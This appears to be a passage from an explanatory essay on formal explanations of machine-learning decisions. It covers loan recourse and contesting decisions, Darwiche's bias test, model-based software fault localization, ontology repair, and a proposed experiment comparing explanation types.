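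Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who has an income but neither a job nor collateral. The contrastive explanations are {job} and {collateral}, so the applicant could get the loan by acquiring either one. This advice is clear only because the features are yes-or-no. If the bank required an income of at least 40K and refused someone who earned 31K, the contrastive explanation {income} would not include the 40K threshold. A contrastive explanation may also consist of a feature that nobody can change, such as age.

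A program can fill these gaps by querying the oracle further. It can find a target value by searching for the smallest change in income that leads to approval, and it can rule out impossible changes by holding features such as age fixed during the search. If the features the applicant cannot change are sufficient for the refusal, the oracle can prove that nothing the applicant does will lead to approval. A method that only samples possible changes cannot prove this.

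Abductive explanations are also useful here, because the applicant needs to know what to keep as well as what to change. Once the refused applicant has found a job, {income, job} explains the approval, so those are the two things to keep. But if the bank replaces its classifier in the meantime, neither explanation is guaranteed to hold.

Experiments on whether people can use such advice have tested counterfactuals, which include the new values. Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, asked people to play a game about feeding an imaginary alien. Players chose a combination of plants, and a model predicted whether the diet would improve the alien's health. Some players occasionally saw how a different choice would have led to a better result. These suggestions came from one of two programs, UFCE or DiCE, both of which let players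 influence the suggestions. A control group received none.

Of the 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment, 24 of them in the control group. Players who used UFCE performed better, understood more, and reported more satisfaction and trust. They also relied on the suggestions significantly more than players who used DiCE. But the control group had less information, since the other players learned about diets that would have worked. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for giving people useful hints than for counterfactuals in particular.

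Results from other experiments are mixed. Suffian and colleagues cite one in which counterfactuals helped people no more than simple descriptions did, in both farming and abstract tasks. Kuhl and colleagues used a similar alien game to compare the closest counterfactuals, which change the input as little as possible, with plausible ones, which must also resemble real data. Novices benefited more from the closest ones. This gives minimal change some support, at least in a game where players have no prior knowledge and can choose any diet. For a loan applicant, however, the closest change may be one that no real person could make.

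### Contesting a decision

An applicant can object that the bank's records are wrong or that the decision was unfair. An abductive explanation reduces how much of the record must be checked to settle the first objection. The refused applicant's only abductive explanation is {job, collateral}, because an applicant with neither is refused whatever their income. If the job and collateral are recorded correctly, a mistake in the income could not have caused the refusal. In general, verifying the values in one abductive explanation is enough to rule out a data error as the cause of a decision. This follows from the definition, so it holds however well the applicant understands the explanation. When the explanation has three features and the record has fifty, checking only those three could save an appeals office a lot of work.

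Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026), in *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, use a fairness test that Adnan Darwiche proposed. A decision is biased if every abductive explanation of it includes a protected feature, such as gender. They trained a small neural network on a survey of 1,257 people in the tech industry to predict, from 19 yes-or-no features, whether someone has sought treatment for their mental health. The network was 74% accurate, and 393 of its predictions (31%) were biased with respect to gender under Darwiche's test.

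The researchers could have got this number without computing explanations. Because the features are yes-or-no, they could have switched each person's recorded gender and counted the predictions that changed.

The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who is over 60 or works part-time. A part-time worker aged 65 then has two abductive explanations for the refusal, {age} and {part-time}. Since the second doesn't include age, the test classifies the decision as unbiased, although the bank would have refused this person for their age alone. Someone contesting the decision would want to know whether any explanation includes age, not only whether all of them do.

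Sonna and colleagues suggest that their results can also guide "recourse", meaning steps that would change an outcome. But the feature most often indispensable was a family history of mental illness, which nobody can change. It appeared in every explanation for 627 of the 1,257 predictions.

Such explanations are difficult to use for recourse because the survey model only predicts what people do. Changing its prediction would not change their behavior, whereas changing the prediction of a bank's loan classifier changes who gets a loan. Being comfortable discussing mental health with coworkers was indispensable to 277 predictions that someone had sought treatment, but the model cannot show that making other employees more comfortable would lead them to seek help. The paper includes no user study, so it also gives no evidence that employers, clinicians or employees could act on the explanations.

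### Finding faults in programs

Programmers have used computed lists of suspects for much longer, but most of their tools do not use model-based diagnosis. *Consistency-based Software Fault Localization with Multiple Observations* (Graussam, 2024) cites two surveys of research on locating software faults, in which 4% and 19% of the papers used model-based methods. The most popular methods were statistical, which compare the parts of a program that run in failed and successful tests, then rank its statements by how suspicious they look.

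Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), tested a statistical tool called Tarantula. In their main experiment, 24 graduate students each looked for one fault in a Tetris game and another in NanoXML, a program of about 4,400 lines that reads structured text. They had 30 minutes for each. Half of them had the ranked list for Tetris and the other half had it for NanoXML. The average times, in minutes and seconds, were:

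| Program | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who completed both tasks, those with the list found the Tetris fault significantly faster, in 8:51 instead of 14:28. Parnin and Orso conclude that the tool helps more experienced programmers with easier tasks. The evidence for this is weak because they selected this small group by its results.

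Ten of the students clicked on the faulty statement in the list, but only one stopped using the tool then. The other nine continued for another ten minutes on average, because seeing the statement did not show them what was wrong with it. They wanted to know the values of the variables and why each statement was on the list.

In a follow-up with ten more students, moving the Tetris fault from 7th to 35th place in the list and the NanoXML fault from 83rd to 16th made no significant difference. Students jumped around the list looking for statements that fitted their own theories, and several gave up on the tool when they saw too many irrelevant entries. Few people read as far as the 83rd entry, even when it is a small percentage of more than 4,000 lines. Likewise, an explanation that researchers report as a small share of all the features may still be too long for people to read.

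The tool did have one apparent advantage. Some students without the list stopped the square Tetris block from misbehaving by changing how the game rotates its pieces, which left the actual fault in place. None of the students who used the list to fix the fault did this.

Parnin and Orso also describe a more successful tool, Whyline, which answers the programmer's own questions instead of giving a ranked list. The programmer can click on something on the screen and ask, for example, why a rectangle is blue. Whyline shows the statements responsible, and the programmer can then ask further questions. In an experiment with 20 people and two real faults in a 150,000-line program, those who used Whyline finished twice as fast as those who used an ordinary debugger.

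### What a diagnosis tells a programmer

A model-based tool returns sets of statements whose replacement could give the right results. Here is a small program that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b:

1. Set m to a.
2. If b is less than a, do line 3. Otherwise, skip it.
3. Set m to b.
4. Return m.

The fault is in line 2, which should test whether b is greater than a. Treating a line as abnormal allows it to produce any result, and the minimal diagnoses for two failed tests are:

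| Test | Correct result | Actual result | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 2 | 2 | 1 | {1}, {2}, {4} |
| a = 5, b = 3 | 5 | 3 | {2}, {3}, {4} |
| both together | | | {2}, {4}, {1, 3} |

The combined diagnoses are more useful than those for either test. {2} corresponds to the obvious repair, reversing the comparison. {1, 3} corresponds to another correct repair, swapping a and b in lines 1 and 3. But {4} is a diagnosis only because line 4 produces the output, just as the output unit of a neural network does. Repairing the program there would mean computing the larger number in line 4 and ignoring everything before it.

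Tools differ in how they combine tests. BugAssist, a well-known tool for C programs, ranks diagnoses by how often they appear across failed tests. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) points out that this can cause difficulties when several statements are faulty. In the example, such a ranking would never suggest {1, 3}, because that set is not a minimal diagnosis of either test alone. SNIPER, another tool for C, combines the diagnoses of different tests and can return many redundant ones, according to Graussam. *CFaults* (Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho, 2024) instead encodes all the tests in a single problem, which is meant to keep the combined diagnoses minimal.

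Even a minimal diagnosis may not correspond to any acceptable repair. For example, if an abnormal line that writes to an array may write anywhere in memory, it can remove the contradiction by overwriting the program's final result, which no sensible programmer would do. Graussam found that earlier tools for C did not define what a faulty instruction could do when it used an array or a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address). Most papers reported tests on versions of TCAS, a standard benchmark program, but left out the versions with array faults, usually without giving a reason.

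*Consistency-Based Software Diagnosis* (Sallinger, Graussam and colleagues, 2026) continues this work on the method's accuracy, speed and limits. Sallinger's dissertation, *Rigorous Debugging Techniques for Software Systems* (2026), describes a way to ensure that every diagnosis has a memory-safe repair. It also reports "fundamental limitations" of consistency-based diagnosis for software, and presents a tool much faster than existing ones on standard benchmarks. Benchmarks can measure whether a tool finds the faulty line, but not whether a programmer who sees that line will know how to correct it.

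### Repairing an ontology

An ontology describes a subject using logical statements called axioms, such as "every penguin is a bird". If an ontology implies something false, a minimal set of axioms that implies it is called a justification. Justifications are minimal conflicts, so removing the false conclusion requires changing at least one axiom in each of them. For example, "every penguin is a bird" and "every bird can fly" together form a justification for "every penguin can fly". Logic alone can't determine which axiom is wrong, so the person repairing the ontology needs to know something about penguins to choose which one to change.

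Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, in *In the Heart of the Beholder* (2026), studied the opposite problem, where an ontology fails to imply a statement it should. One way to explain this is abduction in its ordinary sense, which proposes axioms that, if added, would make the ontology imply the missing statement. Another is a counterexample, a situation that satisfies all the axioms but not the missing statement.

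In one experiment, 63 students saw abduction results, counterexamples or no explanation, then decided whether similar statements followed from an ontology. Average scores out of 24 were 20.8 with abduction, 21.5 with counterexamples and 21.2 with no explanation, and the differences were not significant. The tasks were probably too easy for any difference to appear, and the experiment had fewer participants than the 158 planned.

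In another study, 18 regular users of Protégé, a program for editing ontologies, repaired ontologies in interviews. Sixteen preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no explanation. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, and six preferred counterexamples. Most of these users therefore wanted explanations, but the students' scores give no evidence that the explanations improve results.

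### What carries over to learned models

A technician can replace a broken gate and a programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code, but a developer can't repair a learned model this way, because changing a few weights to correct one prediction may spoil others. The developer can instead correct the training data and retrain the model, add a rule that overrides it in certain cases, or send those cases to a person. A minimal set of features or neurons doesn't specify any of these options, so the developer has to work out which one the explanation supports.

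The students in the Tetris experiment had the same difficulty with an easier task. They could see and edit the faulty statement, but most still needed much more time to understand it. A developer who learns that {income, job} guaranteed a wrong approval knows which values the model relied on, but not whether the cause was mislabeled records, a missing feature such as debts, or too few examples of people who failed to repay. Whyline's success suggests that developers would benefit more from a tool that answers follow-up questions than from a single minimal set.

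Work on software also suggests two safeguards. The first is to test a repair on other cases, because a repair can stop one failure without removing the fault. For a learned model, these cases should include inputs similar to the one it got wrong. The second is to accept only diagnoses that someone could act on. Sallinger requires every diagnosis to have a memory-safe repair, and contrastive explanations could similarly include only changes that the applicant is able to make.

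### An experiment to settle the question

None of the experiments above compared people's decisions with and without exact minimal sets. A suitable experiment could ask loan officers to review past applications with advice from a classifier made of boosted trees, for which a program can compute an abductive explanation in about a second. The researchers would know which borrowers had repaid their loans, and therefore which advice was wrong. Everyone should see the same applications, unlike in Cau and colleagues' experiment, and a pilot should confirm that the task is neither too easy nor too hard. The groups could be:

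| Group | What people see besides the advice |
|---|---|
| A | nothing |
| B | a minimal abductive explanation |
| C | the same explanation with a few superfluous features added |
| D | an Anchors rule of similar length, with its exceptions |
| E | the explanation from B, with a note on what the omitted features could change |
| F | SHAP scores |

The main measure would be the share of correct decisions, calculated separately for right and wrong advice so that blind agreement could not be mistaken for good judgment. Time per decision would be a second measure. If each person judged only one application, each group would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Fewer people would be needed if each judged many applications.

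The same design could test the other two uses. Participants playing refused applicants would get a budget and a list of changes with their costs, and the researchers would run each participant's plan through the classifier to see whether it led to approval. Some would see contrastive explanations and others full counterfactuals. A control group would see the classifier's decisions on a few other applicants, so that it also had useful information. Developers would look for a fault that the researchers had planted in the training data, such as a group of mislabeled records. The researchers would score them on whether the retrained model corrected the other cases affected by the fault without introducing errors elsewhere.

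Comparing groups B and C would show whether minimality helps people, and comparing B and D would show whether the guarantee does. If groups B and C decided equally well, there would be little reason to use computing time to remove the last superfluous features. If B and D decided equally well, a loan officer could use the faster method, although an auditor who has to certify the classifier might still need the exact one.
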